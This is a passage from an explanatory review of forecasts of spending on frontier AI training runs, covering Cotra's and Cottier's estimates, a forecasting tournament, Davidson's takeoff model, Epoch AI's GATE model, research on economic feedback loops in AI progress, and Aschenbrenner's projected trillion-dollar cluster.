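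The analysts left out the 2030 forecast, so their calculation can't distinguish steady growth from a quick rise followed by a plateau. One team did expect a plateau after 2030, because cheaper computation and better algorithms would offset the growth of models. The method also understates the forecasters' uncertainty. Forecasts ranged from $10 million to $70 million for 2024 and from about $50 million to $1 billion for 2050. The analysts paired the two low figures and the two high figures, which gives growth of 6.4% to 11% a year. Spending that rose from $10 million to $1 billion would grow by 19% a year.

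OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and released it less than five months after the tournament closed. Its amortised cost of $40 million was already slightly above the superforecasters' forecast for the end of 2024. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost at "more than" $100 million. That is above the top of the forecasters' range, although Altman did not say what his figure covered. At the measured growth rate, the cost of the largest training run reaches more than six times the forecast by the end of 2024 and passes $300 million, the median forecast for 2050, during 2025.

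Most of the low forecasts were current costs multiplied by a modest factor. Several participants thought that the cost of the largest runs had stayed at about $10 million for years. One team cited Carey's calculation that OpenAI's trend would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024 as a sign that growth couldn't last. Others mentioned cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or a shortage of training text. One team inferred from this shortage that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The minority with high forecasts worked back from company budgets and past megaprojects, as Cotra had.

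The pessimism was easier to understand in 2022, when technology shares had fallen sharply. Cotra cited the downturn that August when she lowered her estimate of the chance of a billion-dollar training run by 2025. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so its forecasters could not take the release into account.

With the superforecasters' medians, Cotra's model gives a 20% chance that developers can afford transformative AI by 2050, compared with 46% on her own inputs, and the median date moves from about 2050 to about 2090. The analysts found that spending growth accounted for more of this difference than any other input. On Cotra's inputs, the largest training run reaches 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2042. Replacing only her spending path with the tournament's moves that date to 2064. Adding the tournament's slower fall in the price of computation, which halves every 4.1 years instead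 of every 2.5, moves it to 2079. The superforecasters also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, which offsets part of the delay.

A companion analysis by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the same forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which uses scaling laws instead of comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation transformative AI needs. With Epoch AI's default inputs, in which spending grows by 34% to 91% a year, the model gave a median date of 2036. The superforecasters' inputs gave 2065, and those of the tournament's experts, whose median spending forecast for 2024 was $60 million, gave 2052. Spending growth again made the largest difference, closely followed by the pace of algorithmic progress.

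The superforecasters themselves thought transformative AI was less likely than these dates suggest. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave it a 3.75% chance by 2070, while their inputs imply about 35% in Cotra's model and 53% in the Direct Approach model. Most of their scepticism must therefore have come from something other than budgets. Even if they had forecast spending correctly, they could still have thought transformative AI unlikely this century.

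### Two growth rates from one dataset

Cottier used records of past training runs. In January 2023 he estimated the cost of 124 machine learning systems published between 2009 and 2022. Developers rarely say what they paid, so he divided the computation in each run by the computation that a dollar bought at the time:

> FLOP per dollar = peak speed per dollar of hardware × share of peak speed achieved × hardware lifetime

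He assumed that hardware runs at 35% of its peak speed and lasts two years. In 2017 a dollar's worth of hardware could perform about 10¹⁰ operations a second at peak, so on these assumptions a dollar spent on training bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Across all the systems, costs grew by 0.49 OOMs a year, or about threefold, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56. Cottier then asked when the most expensive run would reach $233 billion, the 1% of US GDP that he took over from Cotra as a threshold. The dearest system in his data was Minerva, a Google model for mathematics from June 2022, at $3.27 million. In powers of ten, the threshold is 11.37 and Minerva's cost 6.51, so

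> 2022.5 + (11.37 − 6.51) ÷ 0.49 = 2032.4

Allowing for uncertainty in the growth rate, the date falls between 2031 and 2036. But Cottier found that costs grew by only 0.2 OOMs a year among 25 "large-scale" systems, which used far more computation than others of their time. At that rate, the same formula gives 2047, with a range of 2035 to 2071.

The slower rate comes largely from two early outliers, DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $1.5 million in 2017, about 5,000 times what the overall trend line gives for that date, and no system in the data cost more for four years. Both programs fall near the start of the large-scale sample, which begins in late 2015, so their high costs flatten the fitted line. The effect is large because the sample has only 25 systems. They also affect the full dataset, where costs grew by 0.44 OOMs a year from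 September 2015 but by 0.58 from October 2017, after the last of the AlphaGo systems.

The tournament's participants were describing the same plateau when they said that costs had been stuck. The plateau was real, and Cottier may have understated it, since he thought AlphaGo Zero's true cost was probably at least $17 million. But one company's exceptional project in 2017 is a poor guide to how fast other developers will raise their budgets once they see a commercial reason to.

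The two rates also can't both hold for long. If both trends continued to 2030, the average cost would be $500 million for all systems but $80 million for the large ones, so a typical system would cost about six times as much as a large one. Cottier recognised this, but still thought the evidence was strong enough to conclude that spending at the top was growing more slowly. The 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues, which produced the factor of 2.4 a year, avoided much of this problem by selecting models differently. It used 45 models that ranked among the top ten by training computation when they came out.

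### How Cottier arrived at 2040

Cottier's best guess was that the $233 billion training run would happen in 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. This forecast starts from a cost of $380 million in 2025 and grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude (about 58%) a year. Extending the overall trend from Minerva would have given only $60 million in 2025, but he had reason to think his cost estimates were too low. He had estimated $3.2 million for PaLM, the model on which Google built Minerva, while others had used cloud prices to calculate between $9 million and $23 million.

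The growth rate of 0.2 OOMs a year looks like the result for large systems, but Cottier derived it differently. He combined the large-scale and overall results into an average of 0.39, which would bring a run to $200 billion by 2035. He put the chance of this between 10% and 50%, so he looked for a lower rate. He also lowered it because Cotra expected growth to slow after 2025, and because Lohn and Musser pointed out that spending could not plausibly approach US GDP. Cutting 0.39 by a quarter gave 0.3, which he called his independent impression and which moves the date to 2036. Deferring more strongly to Cotra, he cut 0.39 by half instead and got 0.2. He said the size of both cuts was based on intuition.

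His forecast therefore gives Cotra's little independent support. The average he began with has held up better than his adjusted rate, since measured growth has been a factor of 2.4 a year, or 0.38 OOMs. But he was estimating a rate for the whole period until transformative AI, so a few years of faster growth don't refute it. His starting cost was too high by less than a factor of two, which offsets the slow growth for a while. On his adjusted path, the first billion-dollar training run comes in 2027, the same year he gave TIME in 2024 based on the faster measured trend.

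The forecasts differ much more for later years. The next table extends each forecast at a constant rate, except for the 2040 date, which is Cottier's own and allows for uncertainty.

| Path for the largest run | Starting cost | Yearly growth | Reaches $1 billion | Reaches $233 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend, as priced by Lohn and Musser | $450 million, end of 2021 | 11.5 times | 2022 | 2024 |
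| Cottier, all systems | $3.3 million, mid-2022 | 3.1 times | 2027 | 2032 |
| Cottier, large-scale systems | $3.3 million, mid-2022 | 1.6 times | 2034 | 2047 |
| Cottier, adjusted | $380 million, 2025 | 1.6 times | 2027 | 2040 |
| Superforecasters' medians | $35 million, end of 2024 | 1.09 times | 2065 | 2131 |

In 2023, Lennart Heim, who led work on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave a warning similar to Lohn and Musser's but based on a slower trend. According to Meyer, Heim warned that the hardware cost of training one frontier model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Meyer that training costs were roughly tripling each year, because computation grew fourfold while efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3. His median projection reached $140 billion in 2030, and if costs kept tripling, they would pass US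 GDP in 2035. The purchase price of GPT-4's hardware would pass it in the same year if it grew 2.5 times annually. The amortised cost of a run, which is much smaller, would take until about 2039 if it grew 2.4 times a year.

Heim's date, like Lohn and Musser's, is when a trend becomes impossible to continue. Sevilla called his own projection a naive extrapolation. Spending could keep growing at its usual pace for most of a decade before reaching such a limit. How much a developer would spend depends on what the models can do, and Heim told Meyer that for a run costing 1% of GDP "the capabilities need to be quite good". Cottier expected investment to speed up once AI had a visible effect on the economy, but he used a single growth rate, so his forecast doesn't include that acceleration.

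## From 2023: models in which AI's economic returns raise the budget

Cotra, Cottier and the tournament analysts all fixed their spending paths in advance. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) made the path depend on what AI can do. In Davidson's model, once AI can do enough of the world's work, investors put more money into it. AI also makes the economy grow faster and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, so the next training run is larger. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model combines Cotra's framework with earlier economic models of automation.

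Davidson measures progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably automate a task within a year if they made it a priority. This share may therefore be well above the share that firms have actually automated.

### Spending before and after investors wake up

In Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the budget for the largest training run is world spending on computation multiplied by the share that goes to that run. The budget follows roughly the same path as Cotra's until 2030, growing by a factor of 2.1 a year from about $10 million for PaLM in 2022 to about $4 billion in 2030. After 2030, it grows only as fast as the world's computing capacity until investors "wake up" to AI's economic potential.

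In Davidson's model, the wake-up happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Roughly half of the world's $100 trillion output pays for labour, so he values 20% of tasks at $10 trillion a year. By the same reasoning, 6% is worth about $3 trillion. With his best-guess inputs, the wake-up happens around 2034.

From then on, both factors grow quickly. World spending on computation doubles about every three years. Davidson based this rate on how fast industries have expanded when demand was very high. The revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had grown by 14% to 29% a year, and munitions output in the Second World War had grown by 20% to 45% a year. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, so if the number of factories could double in that time, output would grow by 14% to 35% a year. Davidson took a range from each comparison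 and averaged the midpoints to get 22% a year, continuously compounded. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes these estimates as "wild guesses" informed by weakly relevant data.

The share going to the largest run triples every year after the wake-up. Davidson also gives this rate as 72%, but his rates compound continuously, so 72% would only double the share each year.

Davidson sets a ceiling on both factors. He thinks one training run could use at most about 10% of the world's computation in a year, for example 30% of all capacity for four months. He caps world spending on computation at 10% of world output. He starts from the roughly 60% of output that goes to wages, because the owners of AI that took over the work of human brains might earn a comparable share. He then lowers the figure to allow for other costs and for the possibility that AI labour would be cheaper. Together, the two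 ceilings limit a single training run to 1% of world output, or $1 trillion at today's size. Cotra's equivalent ceiling is about 0.25%.

The next table applies these rates to a $4 billion run that uses 1% of the world's computation. That share can still grow tenfold, which is about as much room as the model typically has in 2030. World output starts at $100 trillion and grows 3% a year, with no boost from AI.

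| Years after the wake-up | Share of world computation | Budget for the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $4 billion |
| 1 | 3% | $15 billion |
| 2 | 9% | $56 billion |
| 5 | 10% | $120 billion |
| 10 | 10% | $361 billion |
| 15 | 10% | $1.1 trillion |
| 17 | 10% | $1.7 trillion (the ceiling) |

If the share doubled each year instead of tripling, it would reach 10% about a year later, and the budget would be the same from then on. Most of the path therefore depends on how fast the world can make chips. In Davidson's simulations, AI that can do every cognitive task usually arrives before the largest run reaches 1% of world output. His model allows for a trillion-dollar run, but its central forecast doesn't depend on one.

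His dollar figures also assume that extra demand doesn't raise the price of a given chip. He expects the supply of chips to limit growth after the wake-up, and treats "spending" as a measure of how many chips exist. If competition for scarce chips raised their price, buyers would spend more than the table shows for the same computation.

### How automation speeds up the rest

When AI takes over a share x of all tasks, people can concentrate on the others. In a simplified version of the model, this raises output by at least

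> 1 ÷ (1 − x)

so automating half of all tasks doubles output. Companies can also run far more AIs than there are workers, which raises output further, until the tasks that only people can do hold it back. On Davidson's best guess, the most that output could rise is the cube of the first figure. Automating 20% of tasks would therefore multiply output by between 1.25 and 1.95, and automating half by between 2 and 8. Physical equipment sets another limit in the full model. Even an unlimited number of AIs able to do all cognitive work would raise output only about sixfold until people built more machines.

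Economic growth increases the budget for training runs, but only modestly. If economic growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, the budget's growth rate also rises by four percentage points.

AI's effect on research is stronger. Davidson estimates that each time the world doubles the total it has ever spent on hardware research, the computation a dollar buys doubles about five times, and that each doubling of the total effort on software improves algorithms by about 1.25 doublings. After the wake-up, hardware research grows by 17% a year instead of about 4%, and human effort on software by 25% instead of 20%. AI multiplies these efforts, so if companies double their human research and AI doubles what that research achieves, total input quadruples.

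Hardware responds slowly because yearly spending adds to a total built up over decades. If growth in yearly spending suddenly rises from 5% to 17%, the total takes about eight years to reach 10% growth. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that hardware research might jump sooner if developers were planning trillion-dollar training runs. Doubling the computation per dollar would save $500 billion on one such run, about seven times what the semiconductor industry was spending on research each year.

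With Davidson's best-guess inputs, moving from 20% to full automation takes about 12 years if AI doesn't speed up research or the economy, and about five if it does. He also used Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median time was three years, partly because many draws made full automation easier to reach from the 20% level.

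### The forecast dates

Accounts of the original model give 2040, 2043 or 2044 as the year when AI could readily automate every cognitive task. The dates differ because they come from different calculations. The table gives the 2023 results, which predate a recalculation in 2025.

| Calculation | Year |
|---|---|
| One run of the model with best-guess inputs | 2044 |
| The same, if AIs can make up for less training by thinking longer | About 2039 |
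| Median of the 10,000 random runs | 2043 |
| The same, with a median training requirement of 10³¹ FLOP | 2034 |

The second calculation probably explains the figure of "about 2040". Running a trained model for longer, or generating many answers and choosing the best, can improve its results as much as a far larger training run would. Davidson thinks this could shrink the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. A developer would then need a much smaller training budget but would pay more for inference. Cotra's revised median was also 2040, but she was forecasting transformative AI and reached the date separately.

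Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. His model's median date is 2043, with a 10% chance of a date by 2030 and a 20% chance of one after 2070. That median is ten years earlier than the comparable one from Cotra's model, although both models use the same estimates of how much computation is needed.

Faster growth in the share of world output spent on a training run accounts for about two years of the difference. Earlier AI systems helping research and the economy accounts for about six years, and other changes partly offset or add to these. Davidson also kept Cotra's slow pace of algorithmic progress, and estimated that faster progress would bring the date forward by two to five years. Lowering the typical training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP brings it forward by almost ten years. Although his model adds a good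 deal of economics to Cotra's, the budget is still one of the less important influences on the date.

### Whether investors would pay

The wake-up is the model's weakest economic assumption. Companies in the model don't compare the cost of a training run with the profit they expect from it. Once AI passes the 6% threshold, training budgets grow faster whether or not anyone is earning a return. Davidson calls these assumptions "hacky" and lists the missing incentives among the model's limitations.

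The missing incentives could make budgets grow either faster or slower than Davidson forecast. AI companies might create enormous value but capture little of it, because competition forces them to pass it on to customers. Davidson accepts that they might then be unable to raise money for training runs much larger than about $5 billion, even after the wake-up of many investors. But investors can act on expected profits long before the technology is worth $3 trillion a year. The measured growth in the cost of the largest runs, 2.4 times a year, was already faster than he assumed for the years before the wake-up.

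Strangely, the threshold also falls if full automation is assumed to need more computation while the requirement for 20% automation stays the same. This happens because the model's code works out the computation needed for every level of automation from two numbers, the requirement for full automation and the gap between that and the requirement for 20%. If full automation needs 10³⁹ FLOP, a thousand times Davidson's figure, and 20% still needs 10³², the computation needed for the wake-up falls from about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP to about 5 × 10²⁹, and investors wake up some two and a half years earlier. Davidson defends this by arguing that if tasks are tightly bunched above the 20% level, they are probably tightly bunched below it too. That is plausible as a general tendency, but new evidence about the hardest tasks needn't bear on the easiest ones.

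Davidson answers the objection about lack of incentives by arguing that the potential gains are far larger than the sums involved. Investment in AI was in the tens of billions of dollars a year when he wrote, while he thought systems short of full automation could add tens of trillions a year to world output. Companies that captured even a small part of that would have reason to spend far more. He also tested which inputs most affect the speed of the final stage of automation, and investment growth was not among the seven he listed. His reply supports his dates reasonably well, since they don't depend much on the exact budget, but it is much weaker support for any particular budget, because the model doesn't include the profits that would justify spending $1 trillion on one training run.

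### What an ideal planner would spend

Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) calculates investment from its expected returns. Each year, a hypothetical planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI. AI investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI automate a larger share of tasks, which raises output. The planner knows all of this in advance and chooses the path that maximizes the value people get from consumption over time, giving more weight to earlier consumption.

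With GATE's standard inputs, the planner's best choice is to invest about $25 trillion in AI immediately, which is a quarter of world output and about 25 times the industry's capital expenditure in 2026. Unlike the ceiling in Davidson's model, this figure covers all AI investment, so it isn't an estimate of what one training run should cost.

The figure is so large because full automation would be so valuable. World labour earns about $50 trillion a year. If a planner were certain that investing $25 trillion would bring full automation forward by a year, the gain would be about twice the cost. Waiting would save money on chips but give up a year of that extra output.

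Epoch AI itself considers the result dubious, partly because real investors are uncertain about the returns. In the example above, an investor who saw only a 40% chance of success would expect to gain $20 trillion, which is less than the investment. A private company would expect to gain even less, because it earns only what its customers pay, while the planner counts every benefit to society.

Epoch AI also points to adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly, such as bidding against rivals for the same engineers and equipment. Building time is another obstacle, since nobody could turn $25 trillion into working chips straight away. The *Takeoff speeds report* put the semiconductor industry's yearly revenue at about $550 billion, so $25 trillion would be more than 40 years of its sales at that level.

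GATE's figure is better read as a measure of how valuable full automation would be than as a forecast of spending. It supports Davidson's claim that investment could rise a great deal and still be worthwhile, but only if AI can automate most work given enough computation.

### One round of the loop

A single company can run a smaller version of the same process, even if the world economy doesn't change. As its AI improves, the company earns more revenue and spends part of it on computing power, which improves the AI further. Whether this process speeds up depends on elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

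An imaginary company has chips worth $20 billion and revenue of $10 billion a year. It spends 40% of its revenue on more chips, which don't wear out or change in price. In this example, 1% more computing power makes the company's AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability brings in 2% more revenue.

In the first year, the company buys $4 billion of chips, so its computing power grows by 20%. Its AI becomes about 9.5% more capable, and revenue rises by 20% to $12 billion. The next year it spends $4.8 billion on chips, which is again 20% of what it already has. Growth stays constant because the two elasticities multiply to one (0.5 × 2). If they multiplied to any other number, growth would change from year to year.

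| Extra revenue from 1% more capability | Product of the elasticities | Growth of computing power in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Revenue after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 20% | 18% | 14% | 11% | $20 billion |
| 2% | 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | $62 billion |
| 3% | 1.5 | 20% | 22% | 30% | 73% | $1.1 trillion |

The three companies look much the same after two years, so early growth is weak evidence of which kind of loop is running. The fastest-growing company can't keep up its pace for long, since its revenue would exceed world output by year 14. Well before then, customers would run out of tasks to pay for or the company would run out of chips to buy, and the elasticities would fall.

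A loop with a product below one can still raise budgets considerably if something else keeps improving. Suppose the product is 0.5 and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year. Growth then settles at a steady rate instead of fading. The company's computing power roughly doubles each year, and its revenue and budget grow by a factor of 1.4. Without the loop, the budget would stay fixed and computing power would grow by a factor of only 1.4 a year.

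Outside investors can also keep the loop going by paying for chips before the revenue arrives. Budget growth then depends on how much more money they provide when AI capabilities improve. Budgets can therefore grow faster than sales, but a loss of investor confidence could slow that growth even while the AI is still improving.

### Measuring the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with a research loop, in which AI helps to improve AI algorithms. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The paper examines when progress would keep accelerating even if inputs from outside the loops, such as the number of human researchers, stopped growing.

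With the economic loops included, the condition is roughly

> research loop + revenue that buys training compute and data + revenue that buys research compute > 1

Each loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, adjusted for new ideas getting harder to find. These strengths add up, so loops that are too weak to cause acceleration on their own can cause it together. A revenue loop with a strength of 0.5 fades in the table above, but growth would accelerate if the other loops added slightly more than 0.5.

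To measure the economic part, Cunningham and colleagues would need five more elasticities: how much revenue or output rises with capability, how much capability rises with training compute and with data, and how much algorithmic progress rises with the computation used for experiments and for running AI researchers. The link between training compute and capability is the best measured of these, while the link between capability and money is much less certain. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but most of the money they spend comes from investors acting on their expectations, rather than from revenue. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

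They ask AI companies to publish how much they spend on data, how much computation new models take to train, and how research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI. No public figures exist for how research spending divides. They also want estimates of how the cost of raising money changes when a company's models improve, and data linking the use of AI on particular tasks to firms' output. Some of this would have to come from investors and customers, so better disclosure by AI companies wouldn't be enough.

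For now, Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the research loop, because they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that the research loop would sustain acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

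Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the estimate spreads that gain over the 16 points. The engineers would have had to become about twelve times as productive to reach the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loops seem to be getting stronger but are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration.

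The threshold is at least as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples. They cite another estimate that overall algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. If AI had only doubled researchers' productivity, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain would be about 4% a point and would miss either threshold. The threshold would be higher if research effort has been growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

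A finding about the research loop alone can't rule out acceleration once revenue pays for more computation. A gain of 9% a point gives the research loop a strength of about 0.56, so the economic loops would have to supply another 0.44 to bring the total to one. If the index rises by 15 points a year and better models account for all of the threefold growth in revenue, the revenue loop through training compute would have a strength of about 0.48, enough to bring the total just above one. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because companies also gain customers by advertising, cutting prices and waiting for slow adopters to catch up.

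The research loop may also depend on growing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic improvements helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would bring little further benefit if developers stopped adding computation. Cunningham and colleagues also note that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, so a company with the money to expand can't always do so.

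AI could also become much better at research without becoming much more useful to customers. Improving an algorithm is comparatively easy to automate because a computer can check whether the new version works better, while much other paid work has no such test. If progress were concentrated in research, algorithms could improve faster and faster while revenue lagged, and developers would still have to persuade investors to pay for the next training run.

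## 2024: measured training costs and plans for a trillion-dollar cluster

Before 2024, forecasters had only rough figures for what developers paid to train their largest models, and Cottier thought his own 2023 estimates were too low. In 2024, researchers worked out the cost of the largest runs in much more detail, and people in the industry began to talk about sums hundreds or thousands of times larger.

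### Pricing the largest runs

Cottier and colleagues started with a database of 796 notable models. They kept the 276 that were released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training computation, then selected the 41 that ranked in the top ten for computation when they were released. Training costs in this group grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Some accounts quote a wider interval of 2.0 to 3.1, which is a 95% interval from the first version of the study, covering up to 45 models. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* summarises that version.

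They charged each run for the value its hardware lost during training, at 0.14 OOMs a year, which gives roughly

> amortised cost = value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32

GPT-4's training run cost $40 million by this measure, although it used $800 million of hardware. OpenAI trained the model in 2022 on A100 chips, which Nvidia had launched two years earlier, so the hardware was worth about $420 million when training began. If the run lasted 100 days, as outsiders have guessed, it used up about $37 million of that value. Electricity accounts for most of the other $3 million of the cost. After the run, OpenAI still had machines worth more than $380 million, which it could use for other work.

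The data on Google's chips are the least reliable. Google has never sold its TPUs, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to make and that a comparable chip from another company would have sold for about $12,100. They used a figure in between, roughly $5,200. Excluding models trained on TPUs, costs grew about threefold a year. That is above the top of the main interval, so the treatment of TPUs affects the result more than statistical error does. Cloud rental prices, which avoid the problem, give growth of 2.5 times a year.

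On average, 44% of the cost of a final training run went to AI chips, 29% to the rest of the servers, 17% to the network connecting them and 9% to electricity. This breakdown excludes staff, so Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost, including experiments and failed attempts, of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. If company shares count as pay, researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, hardware for 47% to 64% and energy for 2% to 6%.

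Hardware for GPT-4 cost about $90 million over the whole of its development. If that was between 47% and 64% of the total, developing GPT-4 cost between $140 million and $190 million. Altman's figure of "more than" $100 million fits this total much better than it fits the cost of the final run alone.

### The billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from GPT-4's $40 million cost and projected that the most expensive publicly announced training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The projection is sensitive to the growth rate.

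| Yearly growth since GPT-4's release | Cost at the start of 2027 | Passes $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times (bottom of the interval) | $560 million | Late 2027 |
| 2.4 times (central estimate) | $1.1 billion | Late 2026 |
| 2.9 times (top of the interval) | $2.3 billion | Early 2026 |
| 3.5 times | $4.7 billion | Late 2025 |

The last rate comes from Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026, which puts the growth of training costs at 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI's estimates for individual models have risen much more slowly. Dror Poleg's *Old/New* charts the most expensive run in those estimates month by month. As of July 2026, that run had cost roughly $400 million, only about ten times as much as GPT-4. That is growth of about 2.0 times a year, and the central trend would have given $740 million by then.

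A rough estimate based on the amount of computation gives a similar figure. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 35% of its peak speed, that much computation would cost about $800 million to rent. Rental prices are about twice the amortised cost, so the run's amortised cost was around $400 million.

The billion-dollar training run is a little late on the public record. But few developers publish what their runs use, and both estimates leave out any larger undisclosed run. A growth rate of 3.5 fitted to a group of models over several years also may not hold for the single most expensive model since 2023.

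### Aschenbrenner's cluster

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher turned AI investor, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. One chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, extrapolates the growth of training computation, which he estimates at about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, to the end of the decade.

| Year | Size in H100 equivalents | Price of the cluster | Power | Comparable to |
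|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | A large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity |

All of these prices are for building the cluster. Aschenbrenner thinks it is a mistake to quote the rental cost of a run, because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and a developer also needs the machines for experiments, failed runs and other models. This is a good argument for using the construction price to estimate how much money a company must raise. But Cotra's and Davidson's budgets cover only the computation in one run, so Aschenbrenner's trillion dollars has to be converted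 before it can be compared with them.

At GPT-4's 20-to-1 ratio of hardware price to training cost, a training run on the trillion-dollar cluster would cost $50 billion. The simpler method, counting one-eighth of the hardware's price for a three-month run, gives $125 billion. Cotra's budget reaches those sums in 2036 and 2038, six and eight years after Aschenbrenner's 2030 date for the cluster. That gap is much smaller than the 43 years between his trillion-dollar cluster and her trillion-dollar training budget, which comes in 2073.

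The price in the last row depends on how quickly chips get cheaper. Aschenbrenner estimates that the hardware and buildings cost about $50,000 per H100 equivalent, so 100 million of them would cost $5 trillion at 2024 prices. If a dollar buys 35% more computation each year, the price falls to about $830 billion by 2030. AI chips have improved by 49% a year since 2023, according to the dashboard, and at that rate the price would fall to about $460 billion.

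The cost of whole data centres has not fallen as clearly. Amazon built a site for Anthropic at New Carlisle with the capacity of about 700,000 H100s, at a capital cost of about $35 billion, or the same $50,000 per H100 equivalent. At this price, a trillion dollars would buy 20 million H100 equivalents, a fifth of the number in his table. They would draw about 31 GW.

Aschenbrenner's figures for 2026 have held up well. The largest known data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and needed roughly a gigawatt of power. Growth had been faster than earlier records suggested. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading machines doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, the 10,000 H100 equivalents of 2022 would have grown to only about 500,000 by then. The figures for 2028 look harder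 to reach. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January of that year.

Training runs have not grown as fast as clusters. The table's prediction for 2026 is a cluster a hundred times the size of GPT-4's, while the largest known run used about 25 times GPT-4's computation. A company that owns a cluster of the predicted size can divide it among customers, experiments and several models.

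### How Aschenbrenner expected companies to pay

Aschenbrenner's case rests on revenue growth. According to reports he cites, OpenAI's annual revenue rate doubled from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. He extended this trend to $10 billion by early 2025 and expected Microsoft, Google or a similar company to reach $100 billion a year from AI by about the middle of 2026. He thought each of the largest companies would then be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars more.

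He argued that $100 billion was within reach, using Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers as an example. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would earn about $140 billion a year. He thought the add-on would be worth its price if it saved an average worker only a few hours a month.

The extrapolation is slightly too fast, since $2 billion doubling every six months reaches $100 billion at the end of 2026. It also applies a young company's growth rate to a much larger sum. If revenue triples each year instead, it reaches $100 billion in the autumn of 2027. Aschenbrenner did not think companies needed the revenue before they could spend, because they order chips years before the resulting products earn anything. He expected investors to fund each tenfold increase in investment as long as the previous one seemed to pay off.

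For the industry as a whole, he projected annual AI investment of about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. The 2026 figure was too low, since the industry's capital expenditure that year approached $1 trillion. He had expected it to pass that level in 2027, when it would be about 3% of US GDP, and offered several precedents:

| Precedent | Scale |
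|---|---|
| Manhattan Project and Apollo programme, peak years | 0.4% of US GDP, or about $100 billion a year today |
| US telecoms investment, 1996 to 2001 | Nearly $1 trillion in total, in today's dollars |
| British railways, 1841 to 1850 | 40% of one year's GDP in total, equivalent to $11 trillion in the US today |
| US government borrowing in the Second World War | Over 60% of GDP, equivalent to $17 trillion |

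The railways are the most useful of these precedents, because private investors paid for them in peacetime. Railway investment of 40% of GDP over the decade is about 4% a year, a larger share than AI was taking in 2026. But many companies built many lines, and each line could earn money by itself, so the precedent supports his figures for the whole industry much better than it supports a single trillion-dollar cluster. If one company built that cluster over three years, it would spend about 1% of US GDP each year, more than twice the peak share he gives for the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

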